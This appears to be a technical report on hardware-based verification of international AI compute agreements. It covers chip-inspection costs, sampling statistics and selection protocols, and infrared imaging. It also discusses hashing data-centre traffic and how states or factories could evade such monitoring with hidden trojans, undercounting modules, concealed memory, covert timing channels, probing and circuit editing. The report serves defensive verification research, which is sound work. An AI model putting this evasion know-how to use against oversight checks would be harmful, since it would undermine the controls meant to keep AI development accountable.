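Many laboratories use a dual-beam instrument, which combines an electron microscope with an ion beam that mills the surface. The maker of an older model quoted a price of $1,873,844 before duty and taxes, according to an auction file from Heritage Global Partners. The University of Oregon's *Cutting-edge device gives the UO a leg up in technology race* describes a newer kind, with a plasma ion beam, as a multi-million-dollar tool.

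Renting is much cheaper for occasional work. A company that rents an electron microscope and operates it itself pays $91 an hour according to Virginia Tech's *Instrument Rates* (2025), $195 according to UMBC's *Rates effective July 1, 2026*, and $281 according to UMass Chan Medical School's *Rates at the Electron Microscopy Facility*. An ion-beam instrument costs $102 an hour at Virginia Tech and $263 at NC State. Utah Nanofab's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) lists a rate of $144 from April 2026, and half that overnight, which suits long unattended scans. An hour of staff time costs from $92 at Virginia Tech to $314 at UMass Chan.

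At these ion-beam rates, the older dual-beam instrument costs as much as about 7,100 to 18,400 hours of rental. A state that inspects one design a year would therefore save money by renting. But two states that distrust each other may each want their own instrument, so that neither has to rely on images from a machine the other could have tampered with.

### A budget for one design

For the 5 mm² chip from the earlier examples, with 900,000 gates at 130 nm, staff have to develop a recipe for removing the layers, collect reference pictures of every cell in the library, and train the software before the first useful inspection. If this takes 800 hours of labour, 100 hours on an electron microscope and 80 hours on an ion-beam instrument, it costs $91,000 to $300,000. The hours are guesses, since laboratories seldom publish them.

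A later design on the same process can reuse the recipe, the cell pictures and much of the software, but a design on another process needs most of the set-up again. Karadağ and colleagues explain that trained software transfers poorly between processes because their shapes and materials differ. Changes in preparation or microscope settings alter the brightness, contrast and noise of the images, so the software may need some retuning even between samples of one design.

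The next table gives the estimated cost of each sample after the set-up. The low and high figures use the lowest and highest hourly rates above.

| Item | Comparison of one layer | Netlist extraction | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | 40 hours: $3,600–11,200 | 80 hours: $7,300–22,500 | Transistor count |
| Preparation equipment | 8 hours: $800–2,100 | 56 hours: $5,700–14,700 | Node, through the number and thickness of layers |
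| Labour for preparation | 8 hours: $700–2,500 | 112 hours: $10,300–35,200 | Node |
| Labour for alignment and corrections | 16 hours: $1,500–5,000 | 140 hours: $12,900–44,000 | Transistor count |
| Chips, including spares | 2 chips: $20 | 15 chips: $140 | Number of layers and skill of the technicians |
| Total | $6,700–20,900 | $36,300–116,500 | |

The 40 hours of imaging are close to the average of the four scans by Puschner and colleagues. The 80 hours are the 62 calculated earlier for 14 layers, plus overlaps. Of the 140 hours for corrections, 93 are for misread wires, assuming that software misreads 0.62 percent of wires, as it did in the test by Gehrmann and colleagues, and that a person needs a minute for each. The preparation hours are guesses. Pricing all the equipment at ion-beam rates probably overstates the cost at 130 nm, where polishing and wet etching may be enough.

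The chip price is based on the Baochip-1x, a small processor that its designers made partly open and packaged for inspection. According to CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026), a board carrying the chip costs $9.50, and a reel of 100 boards costs $899. A verification module might cost many times more without changing the totals much. Packaging costs and pay for skilled staff don't depend on the process node or transistor count.

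At 28 nm, the same circuit would have 22 layers to prepare and photograph instead of 14. Under the same assumptions, extracting its netlist would cost $53,000 to $167,000, or about 45 percent more. This estimate is probably too low, because thinner layers take more care and narrower wires are harder to read. If the 5 mm² die were filled with 15 million gates at 28 nm, microscope time and corrections alone would cost $380,000 to $1.2 million.

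Inspectors who examine many samples of one design could make layout comparisons considerably cheaper by using larger pixels than Puschner and colleagues did, provided that the images still distinguished all the cells. With 25 nm pixels, one layer of the 130 nm chip takes about six hours to image, including overlaps. If each sample also needed only four hours on the preparation equipment and eight hours of labour, a comparison would cost $1,700 to $5,300.

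### How many chips to destroy

Suppose a share f of the chips in a large batch contain a malicious change. A chip drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n such chips are all clean with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one altered chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Altered share of the batch | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 100 samples include one |
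|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 29 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 299 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10% |

When a small share f of the chips is bad, a sample of about 3 ÷ f chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad chip. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the batch, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample. If one chip in 100 is bad, 299 samples are enough for a batch of 100,000 or a million.

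In small batches, the number of altered chips matters more than their share. If inspectors destroy a fraction *s* of the batch, each altered chip escapes with probability 1 − *s*, so the probability of finding at least one of *a* altered chips is about 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵃ. With 50 altered chips among 100,000, a 99 percent chance requires destroying almost 9 percent of the batch. With five among 10,000, it requires destroying 60 percent, and with a single altered chip, 99 percent. *TPAD* (2015), which proposes circuits that detect trojans while a chip is running, gives slightly lower figures of 8 and 58 percent for the first two cases.

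The price of a repeat inspection determines which of these numbers a state can afford. The table shows how many repeat inspections $1 million buys once the set-up is paid for.

| Inspection | Price per sample | Samples | Smallest altered share found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netlist extraction, high estimate | $116,500 | 8 | 31% |
| Netlist extraction, low estimate | $36,300 | 27 | 10.5% |
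| Layout comparison, high estimate | $20,900 | 47 | 6.2% |
| Layout comparison, low estimate | $6,700 | 149 | 2.0% |
| Faster layout comparison, high estimate | $5,300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| Faster layout comparison, low estimate | $1,700 | 588 | 0.5% |

Time is also a constraint. Running without a break, one microscope would take 16 months to do 299 scans at 40 hours each, or two and a half months at six hours each.

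An adversary can choose how many chips to alter. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) gives the example of a factory that makes smart cards for bank logins and uses a separate mask to put a trojan into only a few of them. The factory doesn't need to keep track of the altered cards, because the trojan can later activate itself on all of them.

If a state wants to hide a tenth of its computing power by making modules undercount, and each altered module hides all the computing it measures, it has to alter about a tenth of them. Then 29 layout comparisons, at $194,000 to $606,000, give the other state a 95 percent chance of finding an altered module. If altering one module is enough for the state's purpose, no affordable sample comes close to that chance.

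The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise one with probability d, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ. If a tenth of the chips are altered and d is one half, they need 59 samples instead of 29. This correction works only if the misses are random, as when dust covers a cell on one die but not on the next. If the adversary has swapped two cells that look identical in the images, inspectors will miss the swap on every sample, so examining more samples will not help.

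### Who picks the samples

A manufacturer that chose the samples could hand over clean chips for inspection and deliver altered ones. If the state using the modules chose the samples alone, it could avoid chips it had arranged to have altered, and the other state would learn little from a clean result. Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, describes a similar problem in cloud computing. A cloud operator may buy extra chips and test some of them, but its customers can't rely on the result because the operator may be colluding with the manufacturer.

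Both states can take part in a random draw that neither controls:

1. They list every chip in the batch and number the list.
2. Each state picks a secret random number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which commits the state to the number without revealing it.
3. Once both have published their fingerprints, they reveal the numbers.
4. They add the numbers, divide by the size of the batch, and use the remainder to select a chip. They repeat the draw for each further sample.

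If either state picks its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. A state that sees the other's number first could still refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the outcome, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

The states must draw the samples after the factory has finished the batch, because otherwise the factory could make the remaining chips differently. They also need to guard the batch until the draw, and the selected chips until the inspection, because a printed serial number is easy to copy. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang describes opening memory cards labeled with the same brand and capacity and finding a wide variety of chips inside.

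Flashbots also proposes assigning the remaining chips to buyers at random. A factory that has altered three modules then can't make sure that any of them ends up in a particular data centre. For two states, this would help most when only a few sites are worth attacking, and it adds little if the attacker has no preference among sites.

### Proving what a destroyed chip contained

Suppose inspectors from state B report finding an extra circuit in a module that state A built. A may reply that B mixed up its images, misread a speck of dust, or photographed a different chip. B can't hand over the working module for a second test.

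B may still have some of the physical evidence. After a layout comparison like the one by Puschner and colleagues, the photographed cells remain on the die, so A's inspectors could photograph them again. A netlist extraction also leaves the photographed layers available if it uses a separate die for each layer, but not if it uses a single die throughout.

Showing which chip the damaged die came from is harder. A secure chip normally proves its identity by signing a message with a secret key, which it can't do once inspectors have stripped it. Flashbots' workshop participants considered stopping the analysis halfway and adding a physical watermark to the chip, but did not settle on a working protocol. They also suggested doing the analysis in public, like a vote recount.

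Two states could hold such a "recount" with both teams in the laboratory. They would draw a sample chip together, confirm its identity while it still works, and watch it from then on. Each team would keep a copy of every image as the microscope produces it. Neither could later claim that the other had swapped the die. This would take more staff time than the budget above allows, and each state would have to let the other's engineers into the room.

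If the inspectors work separately, a second laboratory can examine more chips from the batch. When 1 percent of the chips are altered, a random sample of another 299 will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. If the second laboratory found none, that would cast doubt on a claim that the problem is widespread. But it couldn't refute a claim that only one chip was altered, and an honest accuser who had found the only altered chip could never repeat the finding.

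False accusations are also possible. An accuser would have trouble adding working cells to a finished die, but it could have its own factory make an altered copy and present that as the sample. Flashbots notes that a trojan is easier to attribute if only one designer and one factory have access to the layout file. It also suggests using microscopes that sign their images, but says it has not studied how hard it would be to fake a trojan.

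Inspectors may also be careless. Flashbots suggests planting some altered chips among the samples and revealing afterwards which ones they were. Manufacturing those chips would create a new opportunity to slip real trojans into the supply. A government could avoid this by giving its inspectors a doctored layout file, as Moos did in the four-node experiment, and checking whether they report the differences.

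### Infrared inspection of every chip

Huang's infrared method does not destroy the chip, so inspectors can apply it to the modules a state will use. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where ordinary camera sensors can still detect some light. The inspector shines infrared light on the back of the die. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the metal nearest the transistors, and returns to a camera with its infrared filter removed. At 1,000 nm, the silicon and the sensor's low sensitivity together make the signal about 100 times weaker than in visible light, so the method needs a bright lamp and exposures of several seconds.

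Inspectors can photograph a chip in infrared after it has been soldered to a circuit board, so they can check a module when it arrives at a data centre and again later. But the packaging has to leave the back of the die exposed, and the method doesn't work with plastic packages. In his talk *IRIS*, bunnie Huang says the silicon should ideally be thin, polished and lightly doped, because heavily doped silicon scatters too much light. Designers therefore have to plan for infrared inspection before they order the chips.

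Huang built a version of his imaging system with manual controls for less than €300 and an automatic one for about €5,000. Each image covers a patch 0.8 mm wide, and focusing takes less than ten seconds. If a 5 mm² die needs 16 overlapping images, one automatic machine could photograph 10,000 modules in less than three weeks of continuous operation, not counting the time to load them.

The detail visible in these micron-scale images depends strongly on the node. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on the blog bunniestudios, Huang compares two processors at the same scale. On the 130 nm chip, individual cells appear as separate dots, and he thinks there is a reasonable chance of counting every gate. On the 22 nm chip, the smallest gates are only a few pixels across. He estimates that an inspector could still rule out extra logic larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops, cells that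 each store one bit. The 22 nm chip had a rougher back surface, so some of the difference comes from the polish rather than the node.

The node matters because the same number of gates covers fewer pixels in an image of a chip made at a smaller node. Flashbots estimates that a trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates just to recognise that value. At the gate densities given earlier, 100 gates cover about 560 µm² at 130 nm and 33 µm² at 28 nm. In Huang's sharpest 2023 image, which has 1.13 µm pixels, they would cover roughly 435 pixels at 130 nm and 26 at 28 nm.

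Memory is easier to check than logic. A designer could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a chip like the Baochip-1x without changing the size of the die, and could make it respond only after software sends a secret sequence of words, so software tests would be very unlikely to find it. But even the smallest memory block is much larger than the resolution of an infrared image. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang reports that the number of memory blocks visible on the 22 nm Baochip-1x matches its published source code.

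He then estimated how much memory someone could hide inside a legitimate block. One block stores 1,024 words of 32 bits. The storage cells are too small to see, but every four columns of cells share an amplifier and driver circuit that is wide enough to count. The images show 16 on each side of the block, or 32 in total, as expected. Longer words would need more circuits, which would be visible.

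Extra rows are harder to rule out, because Huang could only infer the number of rows from the published list of memories. One additional row in this block would hold 128 bits, enough for a short encryption key. Someone who altered the design before layout would have to enlarge the circuit that selects rows, which should show up in the image. A factory that customised the memory itself might keep the addition small enough to escape notice. Huang expects an infrared scan to reveal such an addition on an older node and probably at 22 nm, but he can't rule out that the scan would miss it. He estimates that inspection reduces the amount of memory an adversary can hide, from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes.

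The detailed memory images came from a laser-scanning microscope rather than Huang's own machine, which shows many of the same features less clearly. *Modulation to the Rescue* (2023) puts the price of a comparable setup for optical probing at $1 million or more, though laboratories can rent the equipment or hire an analyst for much less. States could make reference images with such a microscope, then use cheaper cameras to check the modules against them.

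Infrared images don't show the wiring in the higher metal layers. Huang gives the example of AES-256, a standard cipher that scrambles data in 14 rounds. A factory could change a few connections, perhaps only vias, so that the chip outputs the result of just two rounds. The chip would take as long as usual and would still decrypt its own messages, but the encryption would be far weaker. The change would add no gates, so an infrared image would look normal.

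Huang proposes combining infrared images with scan chains to catch some of these changes. A scan chain is test wiring that connects a chip's registers in a line, so a tester can load a pattern of bits, run the logic for a step, and read out the result. A trojan could pass the test by detecting it and switching to an unaltered copy of the affected logic, but the copy takes up space, and infrared images limit how much space a hidden copy could use. At 130 nm, where individual gates are visible, Huang thinks a simple scan chain may be enough. At 22 nm, the test has to be complicated enough that faking the results would take dozens of gates.

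Two states could photograph every module in infrared before drawing their samples. They would then examine the sampled modules with an electron microscope and, if those match the layout, use the infrared images of those modules as references for the rest. A large addition should be visible even in a module outside the sample. The chance of detecting swapped cells or moved wires would still depend on the scan-chain tests and on how many modules the states were willing to destroy.

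## What a mature node costs in speed, power and circuit size

A chip with a few large transistors is easy to inspect but slow. Nuclear arms-control researchers have gone further than anyone else in giving up speed for easier inspection, because they need electronics that two rival states can trust and some of their measurements require very little computing.

### A warhead detector built on a 1970s processor

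States that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads want proof that the objects they see are real warheads. Gamma radiation can identify a warhead, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets about its design. Engineers therefore place an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspectors. This device analyses the measurement and shows only whether the object passed or failed. The warhead's owner has to trust the device not to leak secrets, and the inspecting state has to trust its result.

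Such trust has been hard to win. Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s saw a green light on a radiation detector, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*. One remarked that the Americans had proved only that they could wire an LED to a battery.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in early home computers. The processor has 4,237 transistors and 8 µm features, and runs at 1 MHz. The prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two extra circuit cards. One card supplies high voltage to a standard radiation detector. The other measures the height of each pulse from the detector, which indicates the energy of a gamma ray.

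The processor sorts the pulses into 256 energy channels, corrects the scale using a known signal from thorium welding rods, and merges the channels into 12 bins. It then compares the result with a template recorded earlier from a trusted object:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in bin i for the object, Tᵢ is the count in the template, and the sum covers all 12 bins. The more the object differs from the template, the larger χ² becomes. Kütt and Glaser set the limit for passing at 100, but two states would have to negotiate their own.

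They tested the device with laboratory sources instead of warheads. The valid object contained cobalt-60, and the invalid one contained the same cobalt plus a weak caesium-137 source. They measured each object 150 times, and the χ² values fell into two clearly separate groups. Each measurement recorded 262,144 gamma rays, which takes just over two minutes at the 2,000 per second they expect in a real inspection. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory.

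The 6502 is easier to trust than a modern processor partly because its circuit is public. Enthusiasts photographed the die and published a complete circuit diagram, and others built a working copy from separate transistors. With five pixels across each 8 µm feature, a picture of the whole 3.9 × 4.3 mm die needs about 6.5 million pixels, so an ordinary camera on a light microscope could take it in one shot.

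The chip's age also helps, because sabotaging a measurement requires knowing what the chip will measure, and nobody designing a processor in the 1970s could have foreseen this use. But a manufacturer still makes 6502s, and a state could order an altered copy. Kütt and Glaser therefore suggest examining the chips with X-ray microscopy or establishing when they were made. Inspectors would also have to check the other components, including the memory and the converter that turns pulses into numbers.

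### The Russian and American trusted processor

In *Trusted Processor* (2007), Kryukov, Talantov and other engineers from the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States described a more powerful device for the same purpose. They were mainly concerned about "hidden switches", which could make a device work correctly in tests but give false results in a real inspection. A hidden switch needs hardware or software that changes the result, and a secret channel to turn it on.

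The team thought inspectors could find any switch in the software by reading it. They planned to write the programs in assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one processor command, and to use no operating system. They also limited the circuit boards to two layers so inspectors could see every connection without X-rays.

The team had no such solution for the chips. A manufacturer's documents don't show the actual structures on the silicon, and the team saw no quick way to check those structures. They therefore assumed that any chip might contain a "shadow processor" and tried to keep anyone from activating it. A shielded housing blocks outside signals, and opening it during a measurement resets the processor and erases its data. The device shows its result after a fixed delay, because the processing time could reveal something about the nuclear material. The team also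 suggested buying parts on the open market from several makers. Like the age of the 6502, this makes it less likely that a chip's maker knew how the chip would be used.

Kryukov and colleagues needed a processor that could perform at least 100 million floating-point operations per second. The 6502 handles only whole numbers and runs at a million cycles per second. Kütt and Glaser can use it because they compare 12 numbers with a template, whereas Kryukov's team wanted to identify nuclear material from the positions of peaks in its spectrum. A simpler measurement can therefore simplify a chip far more than an older process can.

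Network traffic in an AI data centre leaves less room for simplification. Even if a 1 MHz 6502 could process one byte per clock cycle, which it can't, a single 100 Gbit/s link would need 12,500 of them.

### How much slower and hungrier an old process is

Flashbots estimates that the same chip made at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can differ by a factor of 20 in cost and 5 to 10 in "power/speed". It doesn't explain how it got these figures, or whether the second applies to power and speed separately.

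The cost estimate is close to the difference in area. At the densities CMP lists, a circuit takes up about 17 times as much silicon at 130 nm as at 28 nm. But a square millimetre of silicon and a set of masks both cost less at 130 nm, so the older process could well be cheaper overall for a small batch of modules.

The power estimate is also plausible. The energy that a circuit uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to

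C × V²

where C is the capacitance (the charge that the wires and transistors store per volt) and V is the supply voltage. If a circuit shrinks in proportion to the node names, its wires become 4.6 times shorter and its capacitance falls by about the same factor. If the voltage also falls from 1.2 to 0.9 V, each operation takes about an eighth of the energy.

Speed depends more on the design. *Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes a 64-bit processor that runs Linux and was built on an open 130 nm process from the German research institute IHP. The chip measures 34 mm² and has a circuit area of 2.7 million gate equivalents, each the area of one two-input NAND gate. It runs at 62 MHz at its normal 1.2 V and at up to 102 MHz at 1.64 V. By the formula above, the higher voltage increases the energy per operation by 87 percent, so running at 102 MHz triples the power.

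In an earlier paper also titled *Basilisk*, Scheffler, Sauter and colleagues (2024) had already improved the open-source program that turns source code into gates. This raised the design's peak clock speed 2.3-fold, to 77 MHz, and made its cells take up 1.6 times less area. If speed rises in proportion as features shrink, getting the same speedup from a newer process would have meant moving ahead about two generations.

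Basilisk is still the largest chip designed entirely with open tools, source code and cell libraries, according to *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions* (2026). Photographing one of its layers with 25 nm pixels, at 2 µs per pixel, would take about 30 hours. Two states could therefore inspect a complete Linux computer, but it would be too slow to keep up with a fast network, because Basilisk exchanges data with its external memory at only 124 MB/s, or about 1 Gbit/s.

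### Hashing a 100 Gbit/s link

Some verification tasks need high throughput but only simple logic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves an AI data centre. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The data centre's owner keeps the traffic and must produce the data behind any hash the inspecting state later chooses to check.

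They describe 100 Gbit/s as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. The number of hashing circuits, or cores, that a module needs for such a link is

n = R × c ÷ (b × f)

where R is the data rate, c is the number of clock cycles per block, b is the number of bits per block and f is the clock speed. SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes blocks of 512 bits in 64 rounds. A core that completes one round per cycle handles 0.8 Gbit/s at 100 MHz, so the module needs 125 cores. At 500 MHz, it needs 25.

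Guo, Srivastav and colleagues, in *ASIC Implementations of Five SHA-3 Finalists*, measured real cores on a chip made with IBM's 130 nm process. The table uses their figures for SHA-256 and for Keccak, the basis of the newer SHA-3 standard. It is based on four transistors per gate equivalent and the same microscope settings as for Basilisk.

| | SHA-256 | Keccak |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles per block | 68 for 512 bits | 24 for 1,024 bits |
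| Clock speed | 200 MHz | 250 MHz |
| Throughput of one core | 1.51 Gbit/s | 10.67 Gbit/s |
| Size of one core | 21,670 gate equivalents | 42,490 gate equivalents |
| Cores for 100 Gbit/s | 67 | 10 |
| Transistors in total | 5.8 million | 1.7 million |
| Area in total | 8.4 mm² | 2.4 mm² |
| Imaging time per layer | 7.4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Power | 1.4 W | 0.9 W |

Both circuits are small enough to inspect, and they use negligible power compared with an AI chip. Choosing Keccak instead of SHA-256 reduces the transistor count by more than two thirds on the same node. A network link carries traffic in both directions at once, so hashing both directions would double the totals.

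Many slow cores can replace a few fast ones only if the work can be divided. The hash of each SHA-256 block depends on the block before it, so two cores can't share one message. Cankaya and colleagues hash groups of packets separately, which lets a module send each group to a different core. Very small groups require more cores because SHA-256 fills the last block of every message with padding. A 200-byte packet hashed alone takes four blocks instead of just over three. If every packet were that size and hashed alone, the module would need 85 cores instead of 67.

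A faster core is usually larger, which offsets part of its advantage. Japan's University of Electro-Communications lists three versions of one SHA-256 core. The fastest runs at 735 MHz and has 18,677 gates, while the slowest runs at 117 MHz and has 11,332. Handling 100 Gbit/s takes 19 of the fast cores, with 355,000 gates in total, or 114 of the slow ones, with 1.3 million. The slow cores run at about a sixth of the speed, but a circuit built from them needs only 3.6 times as many gates.

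The extra circuitry cancels part, and sometimes all, of what inspectors gain from an older node. Suppose Guo's SHA-256 core would run five times as fast at 28 nm as at 130 nm, a speedup at the low end of Flashbots' range. The module would then need 14 cores at 28 nm, compared with 67 at 130 nm. With 22 layers at 28 nm and 14 at 130 nm, as in the earlier examples, photographing the hashing circuits would take about 43 hours at 28 nm and 104 hours at 130 nm.

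The comparison reverses if inspectors photograph the whole die. At 28 nm, the 14 cores fill only 0.1 mm², but the 100 connection pads require a 1.6 mm² die, which would take 27 days to photograph at full resolution. At 130 nm, the pads add little to the area of the 67 cores. The older chip's layers are also easier to strip and its wires easier to read, so it could take less effort to inspect despite having almost five times as many transistors.

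Besides hashing, the proposed gateway rewrites packet header fields in which the owner of a data centre could hide messages, for example through the choice of port numbers. It has to store what it changed for every open connection, which takes about 200 bytes per connection, or 40 MB for 200,000 connections. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so this would require 1.9 billion transistors, about 330 times as many as the 67 hashing cores contain.

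The gateway also briefly delays packets so that nobody can encode messages in their timing. Storing 10 milliseconds of traffic at 100 Gbit/s takes another 125 MB. A module on a mature node could do the hashing, but for these other jobs it would need separate memory chips, or many modules that each handle a small part of the network.

### Why fast optical receivers need newer chips

Before a module can hash traffic from an optical fibre, a receiver has to convert the light into bits. If a 100 Gbit/s link divides its traffic among four wavelengths, each carries 25 billion bits per second, and a bit lasts 40 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A 200 MHz clock ticks once every 5,000 picoseconds, so 125 bits arrive on each wavelength between ticks.

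A designer can spread these bits over many slow wires, as in the hashing example, but only after the receiver has captured them. The receiver's first stage has to follow changes in the light that last only picoseconds, so adding more copies of a circuit that is too slow to do this doesn't help.

Faster links also need a lot of computing to recover the bits. They use four signal levels instead of two, so each symbol carries two bits, but the symbols are harder to distinguish. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a copper link that carries 224 Gbit/s on one pair of wires. The signal can lose up to 45 decibels, leaving less than a hundredth of its original amplitude. Each symbol also blurs into its neighbours, and a signal processor has to undo the blurring.

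One way to do this is to multiply several neighbouring samples by fixed weights and add the results. At 112 billion symbols per second, using ten samples for each symbol takes 1.1 trillion multiplications per second. A chip running at 200 MHz would need 5,600 multipliers working in parallel.

Optical receivers have a similar problem. Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that they need sophisticated signal processors to turn light levels into bits, and that securing such a processor's supply chain takes years even for one country's own use. Some mature processes, including IHP's, offer faster bipolar transistors alongside the usual ones. These could help with the first stage of a receiver but wouldn't shrink a circuit with thousands of multipliers.

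Two states could avoid the problem by using slower links. Otherwise, they would have to connect their inspected hashing chip to a commercial receiver that neither has fully inspected. A malicious receiver could withhold some of the traffic from the hashing chip, and the chip would be unable to detect this.

### The case against chips that both sides trust

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, would avoid jointly trusted chips altogether. In his proposal, each state treats any digital chip that it didn't make and assemble at home as "always untrusted, even if inspected". The two states use their own chips to check each other's:

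1. An optical splitter copies the traffic to a device from the inspecting state, which hashes it.
2. Another splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of the outgoing hashes. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice if the device sent anything else.
3. The owner's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on with new timing, which removes messages hidden in the timing or in the light itself. The inspecting state uses a further splitter to confirm that the owner hasn't changed the hashes.
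4. Later, the inspecting state selects some hashes at random. The owner supplies the matching data to at least three isolated computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. They repeat the AI computation and release a result only if they agree.

Both states must still inspect the splitters and other optical parts, but these contain no logic. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can check it with a microscope.

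Cankaya gives several reasons for avoiding jointly trusted chips. Inspectors have to prove that a chip contains nothing malicious, and some trojans, such as those made by altered doping, are nearly impossible to see. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics and, in his view, have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. An AI agreement may also leave little time, so he wants equipment that states can install within weeks or months, using parts already on sale.

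*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises some of the same concerns, reporting that verification features built into AI chips face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including untrusted suppliers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes another system in which neither side has to trust the other's hardware. Cankaya estimates that the devices his approach places on the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price.

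Checking each other's chips has drawbacks too. If two computers give different results, the states know that something went wrong but not whether one of them cheated. A malicious device could also send information one bit at a time through deliberate errors, so the states would have to agree on how many errors to tolerate. The isolated computers must be built from different hardware and software so that they don't share a weakness. Some of the inspecting state's own chips would also process the owner's secrets. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from these computers could matter, so the owner would have to block every possible route out, including radio signals and the power supply.

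### The case for small chips that both sides inspect

Cankaya's objections are strongest for general-purpose processors and AI chips. He advises against trying to build versions that rivals can both trust, and the inspection effort described in earlier sections supports this advice. His objections are weaker for a hashing chip with 1.7 million transistors. Cankaya writes that the logic for recording network traffic could be simple enough to inspect physically. Cankaya and colleagues also accept that transparent designs and supply chains could provide an extra layer of protection.

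Small chips can also check the work of large ones. Cankaya describes TrustGuard, a research project in which a simple "sentry" repeats a processor's arithmetic and releases the processor's output only if the results match. The sentry's hardware description is 3,543 lines long. In Cankaya's own design, a small trusted device similarly gives an AI chip the inputs of a computation and compares the chip's answer with the claimed one. The device withholds the claimed answer so that the AI chip can't copy it.

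*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) supports this approach, noting that a separate governance processor needs much less performance than the AI chip it accompanies. But it estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing hardware would take one to three years. Small inspected chips are therefore a poor choice for an agreement that has to start within months, unless the states develop them in advance.

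Inspection would be most useful to states that can't make their own chips. Under Cankaya's rule, such a state has no digital hardware it can trust. A jointly inspected chip would let it take part on more equal terms. More countries can make 130 nm chips than advanced ones, so mature nodes would also help states that prefer to follow Cankaya's rule and build their own.

The states can accept some doubt about an inspected chip if they also check its output. If a trojan changed a hash, the owner would detect the change by recalculating the hash, even if inspectors had missed the trojan under the microscope. Random numbers are harder to check, because a sabotaged generator can produce values that look normal. Cankaya and colleagues therefore combine random values from both sides, as in the draw for choosing samples.

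Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) provide arguments for both positions in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They found that no single technique protects well enough against malicious changes to chips, and Cankaya and colleagues cite this as a reason not to depend on jointly trusted hardware. But Ilhan's team concludes that states should combine several techniques and apply the strictest checks to the most critical chips. A small chip that controls what information leaves a data centre would be a natural candidate for the strictest checks.

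The choice between the two approaches depends on the task:

| Task | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving fast optical signals | Each side uses its own chips | Mature nodes are too slow, and a splitter can give both sides the same light |
| Repeating AI computations | Each side uses its own chips | The work needs processors too complex to inspect fully |
| Producing random numbers | Each side uses its own chips | Combining two sources protects against one that is sabotaged |
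| Hashing network traffic | Both approaches together | The circuit is small, and the owner can recalculate every hash |
| Comparing answers and releasing a verdict | Inspected chip, with its output checked | The logic is simple and can run slowly |
| Monitoring one AI chip inside a sealed enclosure | Inspected chip | There may be no room for two sets of equipment and the links between them |

For hashing, each state could make its own chip on a mature node and let the other inspect random samples. Inspecting these samples would show the data centre's owner whether the inspecting state's design contained a radio transmitter or spare memory for storing secrets, but the owner would still recalculate every hash.

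## Tamper resistance on larger nodes

Once inspectors have approved a batch of modules, the modules go into data centres whose owners may have reasons to attack them. An owner can forge a module's reports by extracting its signing key, or make it undercount by altering its circuit. Owners can also practise these attacks on spare copies. The large features that help an inspector read a module also make it easier for an owner to attack.

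Flashbots states this conflict as a general rule, but gives no data for its claim that probing and electromagnetic measurements are much harder on denser chips. An inspector also wants to know the circuit, which should be the same in every chip and remains when the power is off, while an attacker often wants the values that one particular chip holds. Some of these values are lost without power, so the chip may have to stay on during the attack.

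### Needles, ion beams and forced errors

*SALSy* (2023) describes contact probing, in which an attacker touches the chip's wires with fine needles and reads the signals. Smaller wires are harder to touch, and newer chips have more layers of wiring in the way. An attacker can use an ion beam to open a path to a buried wire, or to cut wires and lay new ones, a technique known as circuit editing.

*Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that a modern ion-beam instrument can remove material with 5 nm precision. That is an eighth of the 40 nm half-pitch on Intel's 22 nm process, but half of the 10 nm half-pitch at the "2 nm" node. Small features should therefore hinder circuit editing mainly on nodes well below 28 nm.

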